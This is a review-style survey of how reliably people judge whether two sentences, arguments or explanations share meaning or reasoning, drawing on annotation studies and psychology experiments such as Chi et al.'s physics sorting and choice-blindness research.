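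Some pairs differ in what they imply. In one interview the guest said "Maybe the money will help" and the host answered "It can't hurt, let's put it that way." Nine of 20 annotators called this a paraphrase. The host may have been agreeing with the guest or hinting that the money would do no good. Researchers can miss implications too. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as sentences with the same meaning. Unlike "avoid", "stop" normally implies that the listener is already postponing things.

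Sentences with opposite words can mean the same thing in context. If one speaker says "That book is mine" and the other replies "That book is yours", the second has repeated the first. Wegmann and colleagues call this a context-dependent paraphrase, meaning that the texts have at least roughly the same meaning in the situation at hand but not in every reasonable one. In their harder examples, the annotator has to supply a fact. In one, a guest says that his wife "is going through the same thing", and the host says that she is also looking for work. An annotator who fills in "the same thing" from earlier in the conversation will see a paraphrase. In the Finnish corpus, the top grade goes only to pairs that are interchangeable in any context, and the next grade goes to pairs that are equivalent in the context where they occur. Annotators therefore have to imagine other contexts, and some will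 imagine more than others.

Annotators also have to decide how strict to be. A multiple-choice item in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) asks which two terms describe weather. The researchers' paraphrasing changed one option from "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators found the rewording correct but rejected it because the question asked for two *terms*. They would probably have accepted it in another setting.

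The right label can also depend on how strictly an annotator reads, as in a pair from *PAWS* that Michail and colleagues discuss. In one sentence, "there were 568 wz.1902 guns in the Polish inventory" in 1923, and in the other, 568 Polish guns "were in the inventory of wz. 1902". The official label is "different". Michail and colleagues suspect a mistake, because wz.1902 is a type of Polish gun and the second sentence can hardly mean anything other than the first, though they concede that an extremely strict reader could defend the label. An annotator will answer "same" if they mentally correct the garbled sentence and "different" if they judge only its literal wording. Readers of explanations must also choose whether to correct what they read when a writer has left out a step or stated it badly.

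People also disagree when they rate paraphrases on a scale. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings of machine-written text in several tasks. Paraphrasing scored lowest on an index of how tightly the ratings cluster, at 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 for all tasks together. The researchers attribute this to an unclear boundary between keeping the meaning and acceptably changing the structure.

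### Do typologies of paraphrase help?

Annotators can break a paraphrase judgment into smaller ones by identifying each change between the two sentences. Linguists have drawn up typologies of these changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym or making an active sentence passive, and some list more than 20 types. The typology in Kovatchev (2022), *Paraphrasing, Textual Entailment, and Semantic Similarity Above Word Level*, also covers changes that alter the meaning, so annotators can use it to record why two similar sentences are not paraphrases.

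People agree quite well on whether a paraphrase makes a specified type of change. In *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024), two annotators judged whether a model had correctly applied a given type of change, and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. When annotators ranked paraphrases by preference, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a different measure. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), Chataigner, Ma and colleagues collected human judgments of 4,452 machine-written paraphrases of five types. Changes between active and passive voice caused more disagreement, because the models often altered or dropped other words too.

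Annotators also agree better on which words correspond. Cohn, Callison-Burch and Lapata defined paraphrase by matching up words and reported high agreement in *Constructing Corpora for the Development and Evaluation of Paraphrase Systems*. The interview annotators highlighted the words they thought the host had restated. When at least two of them saw a paraphrase, their highlights shared at least half of the words on average, but the annotators agreed poorly on whether there was a paraphrase at all.

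Two annotators can agree that "club" has become "nightclub" and still disagree about whether the meaning has changed. Dolan and Brockett found that more detailed instructions made agreement worse. When they added a checkbox for pairs in which one sentence fully entailed the other, annotators became slower, more frustrated and less consistent. When they listed types of grammatical change that should not count as differences, agreement collapsed in most cases. It did help to settle one recurring question with a firm rule that annotators should treat a pronoun or short description as equivalent to the full name it stood for.

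Aulamo and colleagues had a similar experience at the planning stage. Their original scale had six levels, including "scope mismatch", "grammatical mismatch" and "too similar, and as such uninteresting". They dropped this scale because its levels did not run from good to bad, and because annotators had to decide first whether a pair was a paraphrase and then whether it was interesting.

### Naming what to compare

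In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied whole documents, including news reports, peer reviews, medical studies and hotel reviews. Two annotators compared 446 pairs for overall similarity and reached a kappa of 0.50. They also made 2,536 comparisons in which the instructions named one aspect, such as leadership transparency or a project delay, and reached a kappa of 0.91. Agreement improved for all five kinds of document.

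The size of the effect is uncertain because the two tasks differed in more than whether an aspect was named. When comparing documents overall, annotators chose among four degrees of similarity, the lowest being "not similar". With a named aspect, they chose among three degrees and a "not found" label for aspects that only one document discussed, which is often easier to judge than how similar two documents are. GPT-4o had chosen the aspects by looking for topics with clear evidence in the text. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, so they knew its purpose. A fairer test would give outside annotators the same pairs and labels, with and without a named aspect.

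Still, the design is unlikely to explain all of an effect this large. Naming an aspect may help where the Microsoft checkboxes did not because annotators no longer have to decide which differences count, which removes most of the vagueness from the question. With the entailment checkbox, annotators still had to answer the vague question and make another judgment as well. This explanation fits less well with the failure of the list of harmless grammatical changes, since that list also specified which changes to ignore. Perhaps deciding whether a change belonged on the list was as hard as answering the original question.

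Hossain and colleagues also gave the guidelines to two small language models, whose agreement with each other fell from 0.49 to 0.22 when an aspect was named. The researchers think the models struggled to find the relevant passages. People agreed more when an aspect was named, but they were answering a narrower question. Two clinical notes can match on the diagnosis and differ on the treatment, so someone who needs a single verdict must still choose the aspects and decide how much each one matters.

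### Carelessness or an unclear question?

Some annotators are careless, but several findings suggest that most of the disagreement has other causes. Wegmann and colleagues inspected 100 labels from the interviews and judged 90 of them plausible. They also checked ten annotators' work and found that nine were consistently good, while the tenth chose "not a paraphrase" somewhat too often. These were the researchers' own judgments, and "plausible" is a lenient standard. In the Opusparcus project, Aulamo and colleagues looked at the time between labels and saw no sign of fatigue or rushing. The agreement of above 90% in *PAWS* is further evidence, because hurried annotators would also make mistakes on swapped words.

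The semanticist and the student settled 43 of their 56 disagreements by talking, so at most about three-quarters were oversights. The true share is probably lower, because discussion also lets two people adopt a common standard that neither had at the start.

Showing annotators the same pairs again some weeks later would directly test whether disagreement comes from carelessness or from differing standards. Careless annotators would contradict themselves, while those with an unusual but stable standard would repeat their labels. Opusparcus annotators never saw a pair twice. Without such data, no one can measure how much disagreement comes from each cause, but the main cause seems to be an underspecified question. If so, telling annotators which differences count will improve agreement more than hiring more careful people.

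### From sentences to reasoning

These figures probably overstate how well people would do with explanations, partly because the Microsoft corpus includes only pairs that share at least three words. That rule would have excluded the air and lungs rationales for why a whale is not a fish. Dolan and Brockett call the excluded pairs the most interesting.

A detail that doesn't matter in a news sentence can be essential to an explanation. The annotators could ignore the words "longtime confidant" because both sentences reported the same appointment. If the question were why Prince got the job, those words might be the reason, and a judge who ignored them would miss the only difference between the reasons given.

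Explanations also have more parts than sentences. If two judges compare a pair of five-step explanations and have an independent 84% chance of agreeing on each step, they will agree on all five only 42% of the time. They might still reach the same overall verdict, but only if they agree on which steps matter, and judges in sentence studies never have to decide that.

Annotators in these studies also don't judge the links between steps. Suppose one engineer writes that the pressure fell and therefore the pump failed, and another writes that the pump failed and therefore the pressure fell. Each statement in one account has an exact paraphrase in the other, but the accounts reverse cause and effect. *PAWS* shows that people usually notice such a reversal within one short sentence. It doesn't show whether they would notice it if the two statements were a page apart, with other steps in between.

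## Annotation studies of arguments and rationales

Some annotation studies come closer to explanations, because the texts give reasons and the annotators must decide whether the reasons match. Those on arguments address a practical problem in summarising online debates. People debating gun control or the death penalty repeat the same few points in different words, and a person summarising the debate wants to list each point once.

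### When two arguments make the same point

Misra, Ecker and Walker (2016), in *Measuring the Similarity of Sentential Arguments in Dialog*, call a point that recurs across arguments a facet. One person writes "Gun control laws do not stop criminals from getting guns", and another writes that such laws control only the guns of people who follow laws. Both sentences express the same facet, although only the first mentions criminals. For the Argument Facet Similarity corpus, annotators scored pairs of sentences from 0 (different topics) to 5 (completely equivalent). Two sentences about the same facet could score 3 even if the writers took opposite sides.

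Earlier researchers had mostly counted two arguments as matching only if they were equivalent in meaning or one entailed the other. Misra and colleagues rejected both tests because these would separate a claim from its rebuttal, even though people can only contradict each other if they are discussing the same facet. They also wanted to allow for degrees of similarity, since some people spell out their arguments more fully than others. For example, one person may write that the only function of a gun is to kill and leave readers to conclude that the public shouldn't have guns, while another also states the conclusion.

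*Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Reimers, Schiller and colleagues, 2019) used a similar definition for the UKP ASPECT corpus, which has 3,595 sentence pairs on 28 topics. Annotators judged how far two sentences addressed the same aspect of a topic, such as the risk of convicting innocent people, regardless of which side each took.

Agreement was moderate in both projects. Misra and colleagues used software to pick 6,000 pairs of arguments that were likely to be similar. Arguments paired at random rarely match, and annotators became confused when almost every pair was very different. Three carefully chosen workers scored the pairs. The correlation between two workers' scores averaged 0.60 for gay marriage, 0.69 for gun control and 0.74 for the death penalty. These figures are not comparable with kappa, because two workers' scores would correlate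 perfectly if one always scored a point higher than the other, even though they never gave the same score.

For UKP ASPECT, six researchers who knew the field independently labelled 50 pairs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. Alpha rose only to 0.47 when confusing "some" with "high" similarity counted as half a disagreement, which suggests that they often disagreed about whether there was any similarity. They agreed somewhat better with the combined labels of seven crowd workers (0.54), probably because combining votes cancels out individual quirks.

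Arguments that give several reasons are particularly hard to compare. If A makes the same point as B, and B makes the same point as C, then A and C should also make the same point. In UKP ASPECT this failed in 376 of 1,714 cases (21.9%). Some of these failures are probably labelling mistakes, but Reimers and colleagues also point out that one argument can address several aspects. For example, A might mention only cost, B both cost and deterrence, and C only deterrence. B then shares a reason with each of the others, but A and C share none. Annotators will call A and B similar if they accept any shared reason, but not if they require all the reasons to match.

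*PAKT* (Plenz, Heinisch and colleagues, 2024), a study of online debates, reports much lower agreement. For each of 99 arguments about banning animal hunting, three annotators decided which of two other arguments from the same side was more similar to it. Their kappa was 0.25. They reached 0.97 when they judged which side an argument took, so they were evidently reading the texts. The low agreement on similarity partly reflects the design. When two arguments are about equally similar to a third, the choice between them is almost arbitrary, and Plenz and colleagues had told the annotators to use the answer "equal" sparingly. Annotators might agree better if they chose between "same" and "different".

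Two arguments can share a facet or an aspect without sharing grounds. "The death penalty deters murder" and "the death penalty does not deter murder" are about the same facet but use it in opposite ways. An annotator judging whether two arguments share grounds would also need to notice this opposition. The near-perfect agreement on sides suggests that people do so very reliably, at least when the writers are arguing openly for or against something.

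### Matching arguments to key points

Annotators can also match each argument to a list of the debate's key points, which researchers write down as short statements. The debate website Idebate, for example, listed eight for gun control, including the claim that owning a gun increases the risk of suicide. Annotators decide which key points, if any, an argument makes, and two arguments that match the same key point count as making the same point.

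Whoever writes the list of key points decides how finely to distinguish reasons, so annotators do not have to. For the question of whether a whale is a fish, the key point "it breathes air" would cover the air and lungs rationales but not the milk rationale, while "it has the traits of a mammal" would cover all three.

Misra and colleagues doubt that any finite list can work for long. Editors of debate websites keep splitting and merging the points on their lists, and new points emerge as a debate goes on. Most comparisons with a list also find no match. Filip Boltužić and Jan Šnajder built ComArg by matching online posts to listed arguments, and Misra and colleagues report that about 67% of its annotations were "not a match". Two annotators who each chose "not a match" at random 67% of the time, and "match" otherwise, would agree on 56% of their decisions. Percentage agreement can therefore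 make this kind of matching look more reliable than it is.

### Explanations of inference labels

Debaters choose their arguments to persuade, whereas annotators in natural language inference explain why they decided that a premise makes a hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 items, with at least ten explanations for each. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all but 12 of the items. The LiveNLI annotators explained labels they had chosen themselves, unlike the writers in *LiTEx*.

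In one item, the premise is a complaint about being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators labeled the pair a contradiction. One pointed out that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other reasoned that someone who hates winter because everything looks dead probably loves summer. Only the first explanation depends on the assumption that both sentences are about the same season.

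Jiang and colleagues found 16 cases like this, in about 13% of the items. They counted explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The share in *LiTEx* was 61%, even though each item had only three explanations. More explanations per item should give more chances to find a difference, so the gap probably comes from the criteria. Jiang and colleagues looked for "very different" explanations, while in *LiTEx* a change of category was enough.

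Six of the eight *LiTEx* categories cover reasons that come from the text: what an expression refers to, sentence structure, word meaning, what a sentence implies in context, a logical conflict, and something left unmentioned. The other two cover facts about the world and inferences from general knowledge. Hong and colleagues had two trained students independently assign each explanation to its most prominent category. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 on 100 explanations from LiveNLI and 0.79 on 100 from VariErr, a similar dataset.

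People can therefore sort explanations into broad types quite reliably, but two explanations of the same type may still rest on different grounds. In one LiveNLI item, an author starts with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and the hypothesis says that the hunches weren't realistic. Two annotators chose contradiction, and both explanations were classed as inferences from general knowledge. One annotator argued that people who write about a topic usually know enough to form realistic opinions. The other argued that the author had given evidence for the hunches. If the author turned out to be a complete novice, the first reason would fail, but the second could still hold.

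Hong and colleagues also report that shared categories track the similarity of explanations better than shared labels do. They grouped items by how far four annotators agreed on the label, and then calculated how often the annotators' categories matched and how similar their explanations were. In VariErr, labels and categories did equally well, because both similarity and category agreement fell steadily as label agreement fell. The advantage for categories comes from two groups of items in LiveNLI:

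| How the four labels split | Items | Explanation pairs in the same category | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 40 | 56% | 54.5% |
| Two against two | 27 | 60% | 55.3% |

The second group has less agreement on labels but slightly more on categories, and its explanations are slightly more similar. The evidence is weak, and Hong and colleagues present the finding as tentative. They measured similarity with software that represents each sentence as a list of numbers and compares the lists, so the scores can reflect shared topic and vocabulary as well as shared reasoning.

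### When the same person explains two answers

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether people can recognise the same grounds in different words. Its dataset, VariNLI-VE, draws on 225 inference items whose premises were photo captions. Five annotators judged each item twice, first with the caption as the premise and later with the photograph itself. Each time they gave a label, a one-sentence explanation and a confidence score.

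Replacing the caption with the photograph changed the pattern of disagreement in 170 items. These items gave 850 pairs of explanations, with each pair written by one person about one hypothesis. One of the researchers sorted all 850 pairs by whether the label and the rationale had stayed the same. Two rationales counted as the same if they relied on the same underlying consideration, even in different words, which is very close to asking whether they share grounds.

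| | Same rationale | Different rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 234 | 157 |
| Different label | 14 | 414 |

The remaining 31 pairs were presumably marked as unclear, a label for explanations too short or generic to compare. Among the classified pairs with the same label, the rationale had changed in 40%. For example, one annotator chose contradiction both times, first because a girl was playing and not learning a new program, and then because her parents were not in the photograph. In one of the 14 unusual pairs, an annotator changed the label from neutral ("They could be in Colorado") to contradiction ("There is no evidence it is Colorado"). Both explanations depend on whether anything shows that the scene is in Colorado, but the annotator apparently treated missing evidence differently the second time.

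A second researcher independently sorted 101 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 89.1%, with a kappa of 0.74. These figures are consistent with measuring agreement only on whether the two rationales were the same. About 30% of the classified pairs had the same rationale and 70% had different ones, so chance agreement would be about 58%, and 89.1% agreement would then give the reported kappa.

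The labels may have made the task easier. When the label changed, the rationale nearly always changed too (in 414 of 428 pairs), so a rater could have sorted most of those pairs correctly without reading the explanations. Pairs whose label stayed the same are a better test of whether raters can compare reasoning. If the 101 pairs had the same mix as the whole set, about 46 of them were of this kind. Kappa for those 46 would be about 0.77 if the 11 disagreements were spread evenly across the 101 pairs, but only about 0.50, with 76% agreement, if all 11 fell among the 46.

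Both raters co-wrote the paper and could have formed a common standard while planning the study. Each explanation was a single sentence, and the same person wrote both explanations in each pair, so that person's habits of phrasing may have made it easier to recognise when the reasons were unchanged. Outsiders comparing longer explanations by different people would probably agree less.

The 40% figure is also hard to generalise. Every item was first labelled "neutral", and Riedler and colleagues left out the 55 items where disagreement had not changed in the way they were studying. More importantly, the evidence had changed. Someone who had read only a caption could not have said that the parents were missing from the photograph. Some annotators might also have given a different reason if they had seen the same caption again, and the study did not repeat captions to measure how often that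 happens.

### Sorting reasoning by its main heuristic

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) had experts sort reasoning written by a language model, and the experts agreed much less. The researchers had trained a small model to help decide whether a long logical formula can be made true. At each step, the model picks a variable to split the formula on and usually writes one to three sentences of reasoning. It might prefer the variable that appears most often, or one that divides the formula into two equal parts.

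Two experts read 50 of these reasoning traces and labelled each with its main heuristic, choosing from about a dozen. Their kappa was 0.37, which, given how often each expert used each label, implies that they chose the same label for only about half the traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a judge, had kappas of 0.45 and 0.48 with the two experts, though the five worked examples in its instructions, on which human annotators had agreed, may have helped.

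Erata and colleagues attribute the moderate agreement to traces that combine several heuristics. One short trace recommends a variable because it appears in many clauses, belongs to critical parts of the formula and would simplify both halves. A model judge found four heuristics in it. If two heuristics carry equal weight in a trace and each expert has to pick one, they will agree only half the time even if both understand the trace perfectly. Some heuristics were also so rare that a single disagreement could change that category's kappa greatly.

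### Why agreement varies so much

| Study | What raters decided | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenz and colleagues | Which of two arguments is more similar to a third | 3 paid annotators with a computing or linguistics background | Kappa 0.25 |
| Erata and colleagues | Which heuristic is the main one | 2 experts | Kappa 0.37 |
| Reimers and colleagues | How similar two arguments are in aspect | 6 researchers | Alpha 0.43 |
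| Riedler and colleagues | Whether two explanations by one person rest on the same consideration | 2 of the paper's authors | Kappa 0.74 |
| Hong and colleagues | Which of eight categories an explanation belongs to | 2 trained students | Kappa 0.79 and 0.83 |

The two experts had the second-lowest agreement in the table and the two students had the highest, so expertise doesn't explain the differences. The number of reasons in each text probably matters more. Riedler and colleagues asked for one short sentence, which leaves little room for a second reason, while debate posts and the model's traces often contain several reasons. The students working with *LiTEx* also had to pick one category per explanation, but perhaps one usually stood out.

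Raters also agree more when they already share a standard. The students had learned definitions and examples of every category, and Riedler's raters had helped to design the study. The annotators in *PAKT* had guidelines and discussed one example together, but they had to decide for themselves which similarities counted toward "more similar". Telling raters which aspect to compare seemed to help with whole documents, and a clear list of categories may help in the same way.

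These explanations are plausible, but the studies differ in too many ways to distinguish between them. A useful experiment would give the same raters some explanations with one reason and some with several, and ask them to list every reason before judging whether two explanations match. If the raters mostly agreed on the lists but often disagreed on whether the explanations matched, they would understand the texts and differ only in how they weigh the reasons.

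### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label. They treat any other label as a mistake, which they address by training annotators better, dropping careless ones or taking a majority vote. Others think much of the disagreement reflects real differences in how people read. Jiang and colleagues cite Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who argued in 2015 that systematic variation is signal rather than noise, and Barbara Plank, who wrote about "human label variation" in 2022.

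Some annotations are clearly errors. In LiveNLI, the explanations for six of about 1,400 responses showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. These six responses were spread over three items, and all had labels that differed from everyone else's. Six is a minimum, because a hasty reader can still write an explanation that looks sensible. Riedler and colleagues removed one of their 22 annotators for poor work.

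The explanations also reflect many defensible readings of the items. In another LiveNLI item, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos on air strikes, and the hypothesis is that he has a very large pundit following because of his stance. Some annotators considered whether "most pundits" means a large following, and others considered whether his stance was the reason for it. Annotators answered different questions like this in 28 of the 122 items. Even the 12 items on which earlier annotators had all agreed received a mix of labels, with legitimate explanations for the new ones. Careless workers therefore could not be identified in the usual way, by checking whether they get supposedly clear items right.

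Annotators also differ from one another in consistent ways, which random carelessness would not produce. Hong and colleagues compared four people who had labelled the same LiveNLI items. One relied on inferences from general knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. In VariNLI-VE, five annotators judged whether a dog playing with a football was happy. Three said that nobody could tell and two said that it was happy, and each gave the same label for the caption as for the photograph. Riedler and colleagues chose this item as an illustration, and it is only one item, but the result is what we would expect from people with stable standards.

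Confidence scores are weaker evidence. When annotators split three to two in VariNLI-VE, their average confidence was still about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed. Riedler and colleagues suggest that people can confidently hold competing interpretations, but people who have overlooked something can also be confident.

Some cases fit either view. One hypothesis in VariNLI-VE is that a hunter is posing with his dog. All five annotators chose neutral for the caption, which mentions only a man, a gun and a dog. For the photograph, two chose neutral and two chose contradiction, saying that the man was shooting, not posing. The fifth chose entailment because the man was hunting and the dog was doing what hunting dogs do. Riedler and colleagues think some annotators simplify a complicated scene by focusing on one part of it. The fifth annotator may have thought hunting was the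 main point, or may have missed the word "posing".

One way to separate labeling errors from real variation is to ask people to judge the explanations for labels, including labels they did not choose. If others accept an explanation, the label is probably a legitimate reading, but if they find that the explanation ignores part of the text, the label is probably a mistake. Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr for this purpose, and it includes 7,732 human judgments of whether 1,933 explanations are valid.

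The evidence suggests that most of the disagreement in LiveNLI reflects different readings. Error may account for a larger share elsewhere, because LiveNLI overrepresents ambiguous items. Most of the evidence also concerns people who label sentences rather than people who compare explanations. The best evidence that carelessness doesn't explain disagreement over comparisons is that the annotators in *PAKT* agreed almost perfectly on which side an argument took but disagreed about similarity. Asking raters to explain why they called two rationales "same" or "different", as LiveNLI annotators explained their labels, would show more directly whether they had missed something or applied another standard.

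## Experiments on how readers compare and recognise reasoning

Annotation studies show how much people agree about reasoning, but they rarely show why people made a judgment or whether it was right. Experimenters can learn more by changing only one feature of a text, or by using material for which they already know the correct answers.

### Memory for meaning and wording

People are good at remembering meaning. In an experiment published in 1967, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage or changed. Some test sentences changed the meaning, some changed only the form, for example from active to passive, and the rest were identical. When the test came straight after the original sentence, listeners did well on every type. After another 80 to 160 syllables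 of the passage, which take less than a minute to say, their accuracy was close to chance for changes of form but still high for changes of meaning.

Someone who reads one explanation and then another is therefore mostly comparing the second with what they took the first to mean. This should make shared wording less likely to mislead them, at least when the texts are too long to take in side by side. But any step they misread or filled in themselves becomes part of what they remember. Sachs also tested single sentences, and a listener could notice that a fact had changed without remembering which conclusion it supported.

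Memory helps less when people have to think of a match themselves. Gentner and Rattermann (1991), in *Language and the career of similarity*, report that adults recall more matches that share object attributes than matches that share a relational structure. A teacher trying to remember whether another student gave the same argument may therefore think of an essay about the same things, even if its argument was quite different.

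### Sorting problems by how they would be solved

The best-known evidence that people rely on surface features comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight experts (advanced doctoral students) and eight novices (undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics) to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would be solved. Participants could not use pencil and paper, so they had to judge how each problem would be solved without working it out.

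Both groups made eight or nine piles on average and produced nearly the same piles when they sorted the problems again, so the novices were not sorting at random. But the groups used different criteria. All eight novices grouped two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped two about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts grouped two problems that look nothing alike but can both be solved by conservation of energy, and six grouped two that require Newton's second law. These were the pairs on which each group agreed most. The novices agreed slightly more than the experts did, so the agreement figures alone give no reason to prefer the experts' piles.

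In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different physical laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted entirely by surface features, and even labelled two momentum problems "Conservation of Energy" because they were phrased in terms of energy. A fourth-year undergraduate sorted by the laws but made separate piles for different objects. A graduate student classified four problems differently from the researchers, and a professor, who had already thought about how he would solve each problem, differed on one. One person at each level is very little evidence, but the results follow the order we would expect if experience makes the difference.

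When eight novices and eight experts circled the words that helped them decide how difficult each problem was, the experts' choices were almost always among the novices' choices, so the novices had noticed the important words. The experts inferred more from them. For example, one physicist read that something starts to move and eventually stops, and took this as a "before and after" situation, which pointed him to a conservation law. Readers who lack the background to draw such inferences can compare only what the text states.

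Experts can also appear to disagree when they don't. Two physicists named the basic approach they would take to each of the 20 problems, and seemed to disagree on three. One called a problem "work" if a force such as friction used up energy, while the other treated such problems as a special case of energy conservation. They differed in how finely they divided the methods, which also often causes disagreement about rationales.

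Expertise reduces the influence of surface features but doesn't remove it. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two mechanics problems would be solved similarly. This task is closer to matching explanations than sorting is. The experts relied mainly on the underlying physics, but surface similarity still clearly harmed their performance.

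Practice may help students recognise when problems that look different share a principle, but still leave them overrating the similarity of problems that only look alike. In *Students' Rating of Problem Similarity as a Measure of Problem Solving Expertise*, Mateycik, Rebello and Jonassen had ten students rate pairs of problems from 0 ("completely different") to 5 ("identical"), in the middle of a semester and again at the end. During this time, the students attended sessions in which they solved and compared related problems. At first they rated pairs that looked alike above pairs that shared only a physical principle. By the end, they rated pairs with a shared principle about equally high whether or not the problems looked alike. But they still gave high ratings to pairs that looked alike and needed different principles. One student said such a pair only needed "a tiny different equation".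 Four physics lecturers rated these pairs lower than the students did.

These students seem to have learned to ignore surface differences but not surface similarities. If the same is true of explanations, training would help people recognise the same reasoning in different words more than it would help them notice different reasoning in similar words. The evidence is weak because the two interviews used different problems, every student saw the types of pair in the same order, and there was no comparison group. The students were also taking a physics course at the time, which could have produced the improvement by itself.

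All of these studies used problems, so participants had to work out the reasoning themselves. A written explanation states at least some of its reasoning, so surface features may mislead its readers less.

### Asking for similarities or differences

The wording of the question can also change what people attend to. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1990), in *Similarity Involving Attributes and Relations*, gave people a standard and two options, one that shared relations with the standard and one that shared attributes. People tended to pick the relational match when asked which option was more similar to the standard, and also when asked which was more different from it.

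Ichien, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetry in similarity and difference judgments*, found the same pattern with 184 students who compared word pairs and rows of shapes. In one item the standard was "thorn : rose". One option, "finger : hand", has the same part-whole relation, while the other, "shrub : bush", is closer in topic. On items like this, students asked which option was more similar to the standard chose the relational match 61% of the time. Other students, asked which option was more different, chose it 62% of the time, so they must have given more weight to topic or appearance.

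On items where the correct answer depended on relations, students looking for the more similar option were right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for students looking for the more different option. On items where the correct answer depended on features such as topic or shape, both groups were right 84% of the time.

Ichien and colleagues think people understand "different" as "not the same", and the extra effort of negation leaves less capacity for comparing relations. An older theory holds that people judging difference count only differences between corresponding features, such as a car's four wheels and a bicycle's two, and ignore features without a counterpart, such as the car's windows. That theory fits the new results less well, because the asymmetry appeared even though all the relational differences between the word pairs were of the kind the theory says people count.

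If explanations work the same way, people might say that the lungs rationale for why a whale is not a fish is both more similar to the air rationale and more different from it than the milk rationale is. This is only a guess, since comparing two-word items is much simpler than comparing explanations. But it would be easy to test, and it matters for anyone writing instructions, because reviewers told to look for differences might pay more attention to wording than those told to look for shared reasoning.

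### People who meet their own arguments

Rewording makes reasoning harder to recognise, but people can fail to recognise even an argument they have just written. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave participants five short logic problems, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. Participants chose an answer to each problem and explained why. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer supported by an argument, which they were told came from another participant. They could keep their answer or switch.

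On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. The screen showed participants an answer they had not given as if it were theirs, and showed their real answer and argument as if they were another person's. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked participants whether they had noticed it.

The second experiment began with an extra round in which people gave quick, intuitive answers before writing any arguments. This let the researchers check whether simply seeing a problem a second time improves scores. It did not, as the average was 2.9 out of 5 in both rounds.

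| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the trick | 53% | 46% |
| Of those, could name the altered problem | 32% | 40% |
| Of those who had not noticed, rejected their own argument | 56% (60 of 108) | 58% (50 of 86) |
| Rejected it when their answer had been invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer had been valid | 41% | 43% |

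About half of the participants said they had not noticed. The true share may be much higher, because most of those who claimed to have noticed could not say which problem had been altered, and a guess among the five problems would be right a fifth of the time. If we count only people who named the right problem, 17% noticed in the first experiment and 18% in the second. That count is probably too strict, since people can notice something odd and later forget where it was. Trouche and colleagues counted everyone who claimed to have noticed, so that the people they analysed would almost certainly have been unaware of the trick.

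The study mainly examined how critically people judge arguments. In the second experiment, participants who had to justify their quick answers changed 13% of the valid ones and 17% of the invalid ones, so writing an argument hardly helped them find their mistakes. When they were shown their own arguments, unchanged, as if another person had written them, they rejected more than half, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

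This is only partial evidence that people fail to recognise their own reasoning. The researchers had changed both who had supposedly written the argument and which answer the participant had supposedly given. To notice the trick, participants had to trust their memory over the answer shown on the screen as theirs. Some may have found the argument familiar but assumed they had considered it earlier and rejected it. The researchers did not ask participants whether the argument gave the same reasons as their own.

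The rejection rates are even harder to interpret as failures of recognition. People who believed they had chosen another answer had a reason to resist the argument, and Trouche and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people examine arguments more thoroughly when they disagree with the conclusion. Those who missed the trick were also disproportionately people who had answered incorrectly, because people who had answered correctly were much more likely to notice it (64% against 41% in the first experiment).

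Researchers could test recognition directly by truthfully reminding people which answer they gave and showing them several arguments for it, including a reworded version of their own. The researchers would then ask which argument gives their reasons.

### Reasons for opinions people did not hold

*Choice blindness* is the failure to notice that an option one chose has been swapped for one that was rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

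Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar experiment on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a slip lightly glued to the first page. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked them to read out and explain their answers to three statements, two of which were now reversed. For example, a person who had agreed that governments ought to be forbidden from monitoring email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that such monitoring ought to be permitted.

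About half of the participants rated general moral principles, and they detected 44.4% of the reversals, including 10.6% that they mentioned only when questioned afterwards. The others rated current political issues and detected 50.0%, nearly all of them immediately. Overall, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Participants detected more reversals when they held strong opinions, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had chosen the most extreme rating.

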